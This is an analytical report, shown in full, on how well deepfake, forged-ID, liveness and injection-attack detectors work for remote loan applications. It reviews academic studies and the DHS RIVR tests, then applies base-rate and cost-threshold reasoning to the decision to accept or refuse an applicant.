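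*Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) reports a similar decline for still pictures. Every detector caught, on average, fewer than half of 8,807 faces made by eight recent generators. The paper compares this to random guessing, but the test can't support that comparison because it included no genuine faces. A detector that caught 45% of fakes and almost never flagged a genuine face would be quite useful.

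### Better training data

Newer training data can close much of the gap. In *SynthForensics* (2026), almost all detectors reached AUCs of 96% to 99% after further training on recent synthetic videos of people. But the detectors had then seen examples from the generators that made those videos, and a lender also has to deal with generators that appear after the training.

Shykula and colleagues tried a harder version of this test, retraining their best detector on videos from a single recent generator and measuring its performance on all seven. The mean AUC rose from 76.0% to 82.3% with one training generator, barely changed with another and fell to 72.3% with a third. Retraining on new examples therefore does not guarantee better detection of other generators. A lender whose vendor promises regular retraining should ask for results on generators that the vendor left out of the training data.

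Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *TwinD*, looked for a more general solution. They first ran 15 existing detectors on 19 datasets. On ten datasets of pasted faces, the best detector had a mean AUC of 96.2%. On five datasets of wholly generated frames, no detector had a mean AUC above 78.1%. A wholly generated frame has no seam between a false face and a real background, so a detector that has learned to find such seams can't use them to identify the frame as fake.

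They then made their own fake training pictures from real ones. For some, they passed the real picture through an autoencoder, a program that compresses a picture into numbers and rebuilds it with a decoder. The copy looks almost identical to the original but contains traces left by the decoder. They put the original pixels back in a random part of the copy, so the detector had to find traces that cover only part of a picture. For others, they blended a slightly altered copy into the original to create a seam.

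They paired every fake with the real picture it came from and varied brightness, blur and compression the same way in both. A detector therefore could not use those properties to tell which picture was fake, the way it could use the lamp in the laboratory example.

The resulting detector had a mean AUC of 95.6% on wholly generated faces. It scored 95.8% on the DF26 videos, although its training data included no fakes from those generators. Of the 15 earlier detectors, the best on those videos scored 87.6% but averaged only 61.8% across all 19 datasets. Training the new detector without the rebuilt pictures lowered its result on wholly generated faces by about 18 points, so the training data explains most of the improvement.

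This is good evidence that detectors need not fail on unseen generators, at least for now. A later section covers the theoretical limits. The method still depends on future generators leaving similar decoder traces. Visual noise and low resolution also weaken the detector, and honest applicants with cheap phones send noisy pictures too. An AUC of 95.6% is very close to the figure in the bell-curve example, so a lender that wanted to refuse only 1% of genuine applicants might still miss nearly half of the fakes.

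### Generated identity documents

Document-checking software looks for signs of forgery such as mismatched fonts, broken background patterns, and areas where the camera noise differs from that in the rest of the picture. Like face analysis, it needs no earlier data on the applicant.

There is less research on documents than on faces, partly because privacy rules keep real documents out of public datasets. Das, Kumar and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, reviewed nine public datasets and dataset families. Only one contained material from real identity documents, and only as small fragments. None covered all three of physical forgeries, digital edits and wholly generated documents. According to *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026), academic work between 2019 and 2025 mostly used generative AI for supporting tasks such as creating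 data, and seldom to produce fully realistic forgeries. A document detector can therefore have excellent published results without having been tested on a convincing generated document.

Das and colleagues tested nine publicly available models, including specialised detectors and general-purpose models such as GPT-5, on 560 pictures of false cards and 136 pictures of genuine documents. They made 140 false cards with generative editing, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices. The test pictures and the designs of the false cards were new to all nine models.

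At their default thresholds, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the false cards and rejected between zero and 82% of the genuine ones. GPT-5 did best overall. Its two error rates were equal at 13.8%, so no threshold could have brought both within NIST's limit of 10% each. Its maker has since released a newer model, which might do better.

When the researchers set each threshold to accept only 1% of the false cards, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine ones. This result is imprecise because 1% of 560 pictures is only five or six, which could be photographs of just two cards. But even when the thresholds were loosened to accept 10% of the false cards, the best model still rejected 26% of the genuine ones.

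Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *FantasyID*, tested digital alterations instead of printed forgeries. They designed 362 identity cards for citizens of imaginary countries, using real people's faces and invented details, then printed each card and captured it with two phones and a scanner. They used generative tools to change faces or text in the images, and ran four public forgery detectors without retraining them for identity cards.

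They set each detector's threshold so that it would accept 10% of the fakes in a validation set. On the test set, the detectors accepted between 4% and 8% of the fakes but refused between 48% and 93% of the genuine cards. Two of the four refused 48% and 62% of the genuine cards even though their AUCs were about 94%. A buyer who had seen only the AUCs would have expected far fewer refusals.

Commercial products may do better than the public models in these two studies. Das and colleagues note that in international competitions, detectors with access to large private datasets clearly outperformed those trained on public ones. The independent tests covered in the next section are a better guide to such products.

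### Asking the applicant to move

A verifier can ask the applicant to perform randomly chosen actions, such as turning the head or smiling. A recorded video cannot respond to these requests, but software that replaces a face in real time can, because it copies the movements of the person using it. Checking that the applicant made the right movement is therefore not enough. The actions are useful mainly because a false face may show faults when it moves that it does not show at rest, and image analysis can then detect them.

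Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, measured this benefit in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. Each volunteer recorded six genuine sessions and 12 in which one of two programs replaced their face with someone else's. A session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five to nine actions in random order. The researchers used an existing image detector that had not been trained on either program's output. Its AUC was 87.8% while the volunteers held still and 98.8% when its scores were averaged across the actions.

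Some of that improvement may come from the extra footage. The detector could average its scores over several actions but had only two seconds of footage without movement, and random errors matter less in a longer average. A motionless recording of the same length would have shown how much the movement itself contributed.

The complete system accepted two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). At the 95% confidence level, the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 26%. Those ranges are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the sessions were independent, but the same six people recorded them all.

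Some actions brought no clear improvement, and against one of the two programs, one kind did worse than holding still. Firc and colleagues recommend that verifiers retest their requests as attack software changes.

Attack sessions also took longer to pass the software's check, typically by about a second. Response time alone gave an AUC of 73.2%, so it is weak supporting evidence at best. Part of the delay came from the attack software and the way it fed in the video, so a lender would have to measure normal response times on its own system. A slow phone or a hesitant applicant might cause a similar delay.

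An honest applicant has to understand several instructions and complete them in time. The researchers excluded sessions that timed out and kept no count of them, so the 11.1% leaves out anyone who was too slow. A lender also needs an alternative for people who cannot turn their head or raise a hand. The method can work at first contact, but like any liveness check, it does not show who the person is.

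### Comparing the video with the licence photograph

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compares the face in a video with the registered photograph and also uses how the resemblance changes during the video.

A face recognition model turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. Write f(xₜ) for the list from frame t of the video and f(p) for the list from the registered photograph. The detector calculates two differences throughout the video:

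f(xₜ) − f(p) and f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ)

The difference from f(p) measures how far the face in the video is from the photograph, and the difference between frames measures how much the face changes over time. A neural network then analyses the whole sequence. The apparent identity in a deepfake can fluctuate slightly as software redraws the face, even if every frame is close enough to the photograph to pass an ordinary comparison.

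The researchers trained the detector on 403 genuine and 850 fake videos from a Korean dataset. Its AUC was about 95% on videos of other people from that dataset, and 76%, 85% and 80% on three other datasets. The researchers also trained an existing detector, which uses no registered photograph, on the Korean dataset. It scored 84%, 93% and 80% on the same three datasets, so the new method was no more accurate on the original videos.

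Its advantage was in handling poor pictures. Under the heaviest blur, its AUC on one of the unfamiliar datasets fell by about four points, while the existing detector's fell by 29. A lender whose customers use old phones might therefore prefer it. The photograph itself may have contributed little, since adding it to the differences between frames raised the AUC on the familiar dataset only from 94.2% to 95.4%.

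The method can work at first contact because the photograph comes with the application. But Amada and colleagues assume that the photograph is genuine, which is reasonable if a thief applies with Ruth's real, unaltered licence. If the licence is also false, a match proves as little as it does in an ordinary face comparison.

The study also took its reference pictures from other videos of the same people, whereas a real bank would use a licence portrait, which is small, printed and often several years old. The check requires nothing extra from applicants, but the researchers reported only AUCs, so it is unknown how many honest people it would refuse.

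### Checking the camera instead of the picture

An attacker can carry out an injection attack through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a camera. Virtual cameras also have legitimate uses, such as adding effects to a video call, so finding one does not prove fraud.

Virtual camera detection tests the camera and does not analyse the face. The lender's software sends requests to the camera, and a statistical model estimates from the responses whether it is a physical device. Unlike image analysis, this does not get harder as deepfakes become more realistic. But it cannot detect a forged licence or a false face shown to a genuine camera.

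Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, tested the idea on 32,812 browser sessions, of which 2,812 were attacks. The researchers work for Verigram, a company that develops remote identity checks. Their models had AUCs above 90%, but the error rates at fixed thresholds are less encouraging:

| Attacks accepted | Genuine sessions refused |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 14.6% |
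| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The paper describes the mildest of these settings as having good usability. A lender would probably disagree, because at that setting it would refuse about 143 of 980 honest applicants, or one in seven. However, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues present the check as one layer among several, and a lender could investigate a suspicious result further instead of refusing the applicant.

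The strictest setting is also hard to measure with so few attacks. The researchers kept a fifth of the sessions for testing, which would include about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of that is less than one attack. The 91.7% therefore depends on the single attack that was hardest to detect. They mention that more training data noticeably improved the results but give no figures.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. The researchers used the recorded video and other session data to decide which sessions were attacks, so they could have labelled a convincing attack as genuine. They also limited the study to virtual cameras in web browsers, so the results do not cover lenders' phone apps or other ways of substituting video.

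### Recognising a customer's own camera

The pixels in a camera's sensor respond slightly differently to light. These differences are stable and leave a faint pattern in every picture the camera takes. Software can estimate the pattern from several pictures and use it as a fingerprint of that camera.

Mukherjee and Mohanty (2025), in *Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication*, propose that banks use a fingerprint of the customer's phone camera alongside face recognition. The bank would calculate the fingerprint from 20 to 25 pictures when the customer registers, then compare it with one from new pictures at each login. A deepfake might resemble the customer's face but should lack the pattern from their phone.

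The researchers tested a laptop camera, a webcam and a smartphone. In each case, a genuine picture matched the camera's fingerprint and the deepfakes did not, although one deepfake came close to the threshold. The test is far too small to give an error rate. It was also easier than real use, because they calculated the stored fingerprints from pictures of clear sky, while a bank would have to use customers' selfies.

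The method cannot help a lender at first contact. The lender has no earlier fingerprint of Ruth's camera, and an impostor who registers in her name would register their own camera. The lender would recognise that camera at every login and treat it as Ruth's. For an existing customer, a match is evidence that the same camera is being used again, which could help when someone asks for a loan through an old account. When the customer buys a new phone, the lender has to register the new camera and needs another way to confirm that the person using it is still the customer.

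## What independent tests of commercial checks have found

Most of the detectors covered so far are research models, but lenders usually buy commercial products, and most of the accuracy figures they see come from the vendors. The best public check on those figures is the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a series of tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Testing lasted from July 2025 to January 2026, according to *Separating Signal from Noise*, a webinar announcement by Microblink, one of the companies that took part.

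The Rally had three tracks: matching selfies to identity documents, telling genuine documents from false ones, and detecting presentation attacks. For each measure, DHS set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal. Ten of 16 systems met every threshold for selfie matching, but only one of seven did for document checks and two of 18 for detecting presentation attacks.

The Maryland Test Facility, which hosted the tests, publishes the results under aliases such as "DVS 6". Vendors decide whether to reveal their alias, and those with good results have more reason to. Paravision, a face recognition company that took part, advises buyers to ask whether a vendor entered the liveness track and under which alias, a question that is just as useful for the other two tracks.

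### Selfie matching

The 16 systems compared selfies of 1,632 volunteers, taken on three models of phone, with the portraits on genuine state-issued documents. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* lists the main limits:

| Measure | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selfies the system could not process | 5% | 1% |
| Document pictures the system could not process | 5% | 1% |
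| Genuine holders refused | 5% | 1% |
| Impostors accepted | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Five systems met all of these goals. The trade news site Biometric Update reported in *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* that three others failed to match genuine holders more than half the time. Some systems had trouble before comparing any faces because they could not crop the portrait out of the document picture.

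For the median system, the false match rate was about 11 times as high for impostors who resembled the document holder in age, sex and race as for random impostors. Fayyaz (2026), in *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025*, gives the counts for one of the five best systems. It made 146 false matches in about 7.9 million ordinary comparisons, or one in 54,000, and 50 in about 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or one in 5,000. Fayyaz, writing for the vendor, describes the second result as within both the threshold and the goal, but it meets only the threshold, since 0.02% is twice the goal. A thief with several stolen licences has good reason to use the one whose holder they most resemble, so the figure for similar people is more relevant to lenders.

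The total of nearly eight million is about what results from comparing each volunteer's selfies from three phones with everyone else's document. The impostors were therefore probably other volunteers showing their own faces, so a system could meet every goal in this track and still accept altered selfies like those in the ABN AMRO case.

### Identity documents

The document results were far worse. Four of the seven systems exceeded the 10% threshold for refusing genuine documents and five exceeded the 10% threshold for accepting false ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Both thresholds match NIST's limit.

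Microblink's system was the only one to meet every threshold and the only one to meet the goal for false acceptances. It accepted 0.88% of false documents and refused 3.15% of genuine ones. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that a system from Incode, another large vendor, refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of false ones. For the invented lender with 980 genuine and 20 false licences, Microblink's system would refuse about 31 honest applicants and probably accept no false licences, while Incode's would refuse about six applicants and accept about three false licences. Which system is better depends on what each mistake costs, which the next section covers.

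A third system refused more than 97% of genuine documents but accepted more than 10% of false ones. Refusing 97% of all documents at random would have let through only 3% of the false ones. If both rates describe the same test conditions, a false document was more than three times as likely to pass as a genuine one. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a check is secure.

Incode has since advertised its result as the "lowest document fraud rate (DFRR)" among the systems tested. DFRR actually stands for document false reject rate, the FIDO Alliance's term for how often a check wrongly rejects honest applicants' documents. Incode had the lowest DFRR but missed the threshold on the measure that concerns fraud.

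Accounts differ on which states' documents DHS used. Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* reports more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, and the company's webinar announcement says 24 states, which matches if Washington is counted as a state. Microblink's account is more likely to be right because the company took part and its figures are specific. Maryland and California were probably the states in the selfie track, since Fayyaz says that track used documents from two states and Paravision's results show that Maryland was one of them.

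The false documents came through a DHS investigations laboratory. Neither Biometric Update nor Microblink gives separate results for AI-made documents, so the error rates may not apply to generated identities.

DHS had run a similar test in 2024, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. Twelve document systems examined 1,000 genuine and 1,000 false cards, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS did not release the detailed results but found that performance depended on the issuing state and the phone used. It recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted that figure. Six of the seven systems in the later Rally would not have met it for both kinds of error.

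### Liveness

The liveness track used 645 volunteers and the same three phone models. Paravision's *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026) describes three classes of presentation attack. Class A covers simple attacks such as printed photographs and screen replays, class B covers attacks that take moderate effort, including masks, and class C covers those that require specialised hardware or more money.

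Twelve of the systems were passive and six were active. In the passive test, software examined pictures that the testers had already collected. In the active test, volunteers went through the vendor's complete capture process. "Active" usually means the user must do something, such as turn their head, but one of the six, from Identy.io, asks for no gestures.

Eight of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for refusing genuine users, but only Paravision's met the threshold for accepting attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The next-best passive system accepted attacks about eight times as often. Three of the six active systems met the threshold for attacks and two met the one for genuine users, but only one, from Idemia Public Security, met both. The three best-documented results are:

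| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds |

Paravision's time covers only the software's analysis, while the other two also include taking the picture, so the table does not show that Paravision's check is ten times as fast for an applicant.

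Idemia's system met the 5% refusal threshold with a rate of 4.8%, and Identy.io's missed it with a rate of 6%. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't a good reason for a lender to reject a product. Even if all 645 volunteers had tried both systems, those rates would amount to 31 and 39 people, and a measured rate of 6% would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 8%.

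Incode explains that DHS reported each system's result for the type of attack it handled worst, not an average across types. If a system stopped every attack of three types but accepted 13% of a fourth, its published rate would be 13%. This is a sensible way to report security, because an attacker who learns which type works will keep using it. But a lender can't compare these rates with averages from another laboratory. The worst result from several small samples will also be partly due to chance, so some systems may be a little better than their published rates.

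In the 2024 demonstration, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while another system accepted 88% of printed photographs and screen replays. Only one system stopped every attack in the later Rally, but the systems and attacks may have differed, so this does not show that products got worse. The active systems in 2024 rejected 20% of genuine users aged 46 or over, compared with 9% of younger adults, so a lender with many older customers has reason to ask for results by age.

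### Genuine users in poor light

Laboratories often test under good lighting, with staff to help. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how commercial systems perform without those advantages. The researchers come from DHS and from the laboratory at the technology contractor SAIC that collected the data. In September 2024 they photographed 634 volunteers and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive liveness systems. Each vendor had set its system to refuse 1% of genuine users.

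The researchers counted a system as acceptable if it refused no more than 3% of genuine users on each of three phones. Seven of the nine systems qualified under office lighting with a staff member guiding the volunteer. Four qualified when volunteers used an app that took the picture automatically, and only one qualified in dim light. One system refused nobody under office lighting, but in dim light it refused 66% of people photographed with an iPhone and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung phone.

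In a statistical model fitted to all the results, a typical system that refuses 1.4% of genuine users under office lighting would refuse 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light. The lighting for automatic capture was also warmer and came more from the front, so the app may not account for the whole difference. The dim setting was very dark, at no more than 20 lux compared with at least 600 in the office setting, though people do apply for loans at home in the evening.

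The study included no attacks, so software that accepted every picture would have had a perfect score. The one system that stayed below 3% throughout is therefore not necessarily secure. Howard and colleagues also warn that an organisation with too many refusals may loosen the settings, which weakens the check against attacks even in good light.

### When an applicant has to pass every check

DHS formed 3,024 combinations of products for checking documents, matching faces and testing liveness, according to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). The median combination accepted 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and acceptance of genuine users.

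Fairly ordinary failure rates can produce a result this bad. If three checks each accept 77% of genuine users and their errors are unrelated, 46% of users will pass all three. The median also includes many combinations that no careful buyer would choose, because one very poor product worsens the result of every combination that includes it. SAIC sells testing services, so it has an interest in showing that buyers need them. Its figures are still a good reason for a lender to measure the whole process, not just its parts.

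Complete services can do better than the median combination. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), volunteers used their own phones to try five commercial services in random order. According to SAIC, the median service accepted 85% of genuine users, with significant differences between demographic groups. That is much better than 46%, but the service still rejected about one genuine user in seven.

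### What "zero attacks accepted" means

Identy.io had the best result on attacks in the Rally, a rate of zero, but its true rate could be higher. A result of zero is stronger evidence of a low true rate when the test includes more attacks.

Suppose that a system accepts a share p of all attacks of a certain kind. The probability that it refuses all of n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level, set this probability to 5%:

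(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

| Attacks tried, none accepted | Highest plausible acceptance rate |
|---:|---:|
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Identy.io's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), does not give the number of attacks. If there were 60 of each type, a system with a true acceptance rate of 3.3% for one type, the rate published for Idemia's system, would have about a 13% chance of stopping all 60. Zero accepted attacks would then be weak evidence that Identy.io's system is more secure than Idemia's.

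The rule also assumes that the attacks are independent, which they often aren't. If testers try each of ten masks 15 times, they make 150 attempts. But if a given mask either always works or never does, they have effectively run only ten trials. The rule is a poor approximation for so few trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%, compared with the 2% calculated from 150 attempts. A buyer should therefore ask how many different masks, photographs or recordings the testers used, as well as how many attempts they made.

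A test result applies only to the kinds of attack that were tested, however many trials were run. The vendor Aware announced that its active system had stopped every attack in classes A and B, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. That claim doesn't cover class C, the most demanding of the three.

### Certificates for presentation attacks

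Vendors are more likely to show a buyer a certificate than a full set of test results. Many certificates refer to ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection and reporting errors. Paravision points out that ISO 30107 does not define levels of attack or set acceptable error rates. A lender therefore cannot tell from the claim "ISO 30107-3 compliant" how difficult the test attacks were or how often the product failed.

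Laboratories fill in the missing rules themselves. iBeta, the best-known laboratory in this field, tests products against three levels of attack. According to Paravision, a product must block every attack to pass but can often refuse up to 15% of genuine users, and iBeta publishes only the fact that it passed. Paravision did well in the Rally and so benefits if buyers prefer the Rally to iBeta's tests, but Identy.io's results support its argument. Identy.io reports that its product refused no genuine users in iBeta's tests at the first two levels. In the Rally, the product refused 3.4% on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones.

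The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the rules for a separate certification programme, which has covered face verification for remote applicants since 2024. It includes deepfake videos among the presentation attacks at two levels, so a FIDO certificate is more relevant to generated identities than one based only on masks and photographs, though the deepfakes are still shown to a camera.

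A test result also applies only to the version and settings tested. Incode notes that DHS tested a fixed configuration, while vendors keep adjusting the products their customers use. An adjustment may improve the product, but the lender has no independent evidence that it did. A contract could require the vendor to report such changes and supply new error rates.

### Injection attacks need a separate test

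The Rally almost certainly did not test injection attacks. Paravision describes all three classes in the liveness track as presentation attacks, and Identy.io treats injection as a separate threat in its announcement. The testers gave the passive systems pictures they had already collected, so that part of the Rally couldn't have tested whether a product protects the path from the camera.

The one contrary account is an Incode blog post, which states that the document track covered injection and that Incode's product resisted it. But the post also places liveness testing in the document track, while another Incode post correctly puts it in a separate track. It also states that the product caught false documents at the rate set by the programme's goals, though the product missed even the threshold. These errors make the post too unreliable to outweigh the other accounts.

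A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks. Carta (2025), the specification's editor, explains in the presentation *Injection attack* that ISO/IEC 30107 covers only presentation attacks. Under CEN/TS 18099, testers first look for an injection attack that gets past the product. If they find one, they check whether they can repeat it, then rate it using the specification's method. The three levels of testing, basic, substantial and high, differ in the number of attacks and the days allowed.

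A pass means that skilled testers found no serious way through in the time they had. It is not an error rate, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply. This kind of test suits injection, because an attack that works once may work almost every time until the vendor fixes the weakness. But a pass at the basic level, after a short search, is much weaker evidence than one at the high level. Carta, whose company sells such tests, cautions that no system is free of vulnerabilities.

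CEN, the European standards body, published its specification for injection testing, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024, and work on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, began in January 2025. ETSI TS 119 461, the European rules for checking the identity of people who use trust services such as electronic signatures, already requires independent testing under CEN/TS 18099, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). The European rules do not bind American lenders, and the US customer identification rule has no equivalent requirement. An American lender can still ask its vendor for a CEN/TS 18099 report, and should check which level it covers and whether the testers attacked the phone app, the website or both.

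## Deciding whether to accept an applicant who may be fabricated

When Ruth Keller's licence passes a check, the lender still needs to know how likely she is to be fabricated and whether that is likely enough to refuse her. The check's error rate alone can't settle this. The lender can decide in five steps: start with the base rate of fabricated applicants, judge how strongly the check's result counts for or against fabrication, update the probability, weigh the harm of accepting a fabricated applicant against that of refusing a genuine one, and act. Here, a fabricated applicant is anyone using a synthetic or stolen identity.

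### From the base rate to one applicant

A base rate of about 1% is realistic for an ordinary bank. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal et al., 2022) describes eight months of online applications to a large consumer bank, where fraudsters either impersonated real people or made up identities. Each month, between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications were fraudulent. The true share was probably a little higher, because some false customers will have gone unnoticed.

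Suppose 100,000 people apply to Ruth's lender and 1% of them are fabricated. The lender's document check refuses 0.6% of genuine documents and accepts 13.8% of false ones, the rates Biometric Update reported for Incode's system in the Homeland Security tests. To keep the example simple, every fabricated applicant sends a false document.

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine | 98,406 | 594 | 99,000 |
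| Fabricated | 138 | 862 | 1,000 |
| Share fabricated | 0.14% | 59% | 1% |

If Ruth passes the check, the probability that she is fabricated falls from 1% to 0.14%, and if she fails, it rises to 59%. The check wrongly refuses only 0.6% of honest people, but if Ruth fails, there is still a 41% chance that she is honest.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers without a table. It measures how much more probable a result is for a fabricated applicant than for a genuine one. For a pass it is 13.8% ÷ 99.4%, or about 0.14, and for a failure it is 86.2% ÷ 0.6%, or about 144. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then takes a simple form:

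odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

At a base rate of 1%, the odds that an applicant is fabricated are 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by a likelihood ratio of 144 gives about 1.45 to 1, or a probability of 59%.

### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the updated probability that the applicant is fabricated, G the lender's average gain from a genuine customer and L its average loss from a fabricated one. Refusing brings in nothing and costs nothing. Accepting brings in, on average:

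(1 − p) × G − p × L

The lender should accept if this is above zero. Rearranging gives the rule:

accept if p < G / (G + L)

If the average profit from a genuine customer (G) is $200 and the average loss on a fabricated one (L) is $5,000, accepting an applicant is profitable on average only when the probability that the applicant is fabricated is below G/(G + L), which is 200/5,200, or 3.8%. The loss on one fabricated customer equals the profit from 25 genuine ones. G accounts for genuine customers who lose their jobs and default, and L accounts for payments made in a fabricated borrower's name before they stop.

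Ruth, whose licence passed the check, has a 0.14% chance of being fabricated. The lender should accept her because it will earn about $193 on average from each applicant like her. An applicant whose licence failed has a 59% chance of being fabricated, and the lender would lose about $2,880 on average for each one it accepted.

A threshold of 3.8% means refusing some applicants who are 95% likely to be honest, which feels wrong to many people. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes that it can be rational to decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Experts who judge by feel may use a very different threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of treatment decisions, found that most doctors would not treat a patient whose probability of having tuberculosis was below 20%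 to 50%. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of the drugs put the threshold at 2% to 3%. If G and L are right, a fraud reviewer who refuses only applicants who are "more likely than not" to be fabricated would also be setting the threshold too high.

A lender can get G and L wrong by counting the same $200 twice, as a gain when it accepts a genuine customer and as a loss when it refuses one. This raises the threshold to 400/5,400, or 7.4%. Elkan advises measuring every outcome from a single baseline, the lender's position before it decides, and criticises the cost table supplied with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants for failing to do so. The table included a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The error would not have changed any single decision, because the threshold is one in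 six either way, but it does distort the totals that a bank would use to compare one group of customers with another.

The rule also counts only the lender's gains and losses. A wrongly refused applicant may be left without a bank account or credit. If society values that harm at $300, the effective gain from accepting a genuine applicant is $500 and the threshold rises to 9.1%. Losses to other people, such as the fraud victims in the ABN AMRO case, lower the threshold. If a fabricated customer does $20,000 of damage in all, and the harm of wrongful refusal is left out, the threshold falls to 1%, and the lender should be far stricter than its own gains and losses would justify.

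A bank can't always follow the profit rule, either. If it gained $2,000 from each genuine customer, the threshold would be 29%, and under the rule it would accept someone with a one-in-four chance of being fabricated. The customer identification rule in the eCFR sets no numerical limit, but a bank would struggle to argue that it had a "reasonable belief" about who such a customer was.

### The same pass at a base rate of 30%

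Some organisations have far higher base rates. California's community colleges attract people who apply under false identities to collect financial aid. According to CalMatters (2026), the colleges' state office suspected about 20% of applicants of fraud in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% in spring 2025. ABC7 News' *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges* reports that the colleges confirmed 31.4% for all of 2024.

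If 30% of the lender's 100,000 applicants were fabricated, the same document check would give these results:

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine | 69,580 | 420 | 70,000 |
| Fabricated | 4,140 | 25,860 | 30,000 |
| Share fabricated | 5.6% | 98.4% | 30% |

The check has not changed and still catches 86% of false documents, but an applicant who passes now has a 5.6% chance of being fabricated, which is above the 3.8% threshold. If the lender accepted everyone who passed, it would lose an average of about $92 per applicant accepted. With this check and these stakes, a pass justifies accepting an applicant only while fewer than about 22% of all applicants are fabricated.

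Software that reports a probability instead of a pass or a failure has the same weakness, because the probability depends on the base rate in its training data. Elkan gives a formula for correcting it. The lender converts the probability to odds, multiplies by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. If software trained at a base rate of 1% gives an applicant a 2% chance of being fabricated, the corrected probability at a base rate of 30% is 46%. The formula assumes that the proportions of genuine and fabricated applicants have changed but that each group looks the same as before. It will be wrong if the increase comes from a new kind of fake that the software cannot recognise.

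The base rate also affects which product a lender should buy. Microblink's system refused 3.15% of genuine documents and accepted 0.88% of false ones. With G at $200 and L at $5,000, it is as profitable as Incode's at a base rate of about 0.8%, less profitable below that rate, and more profitable above it. The base rate at the bank described by Jesus and colleagues was slightly above 0.8% in every month, so the bank would have had a small reason to prefer Microblink's. A college with a base rate of 30% would have a very strong reason to prefer it, because an applicant who passed would have only a 0.4% chance of being fabricated.

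The lender has to choose which group of applicants to use for the base rate. Applicants from an advertising partner may be fabricated ten times as often as those from a branch's website, and a single average would then be too lenient for the first group and too strict for the second. But very small groups have too few known cases to give a reliable rate.

### When a pass counts against the applicant

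The worst document check in Biometric Update's report on the Homeland Security tests passed false documents more often than genuine ones. If it refuses exactly 97% of genuine documents and accepts 10% of false ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 (10% ÷ 3%) and raises the probability of fabrication from 1% to 3.3%. A failure lowers it to 0.9%.

Both figures are below the 3.8% threshold, so a lender with a base rate of 1% should ignore this check. At a base rate of 2%, the probability that an applicant is fabricated is 6.4% after a pass and 1.9% after a failure. On these figures alone, the lender would do best to refuse applicants who pass and accept those who fail. No lender should do this, because forgers could easily learn to fail the check. It would be more sensible to find out why the system refuses nearly every real licence. A lender that looked only at the false acceptance rate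 of 10% would think this system was better than Incode's.

### When genuine and fabricated applicants look alike

A thief who applies with Ruth's real licence passes the document check exactly as often as Ruth would. So does an applicant whose generated licence has no flaw that the software can find. Because fraudulent and genuine applicants are equally likely to pass in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the result of the check doesn't change the lender's odds that the applicant is genuine.

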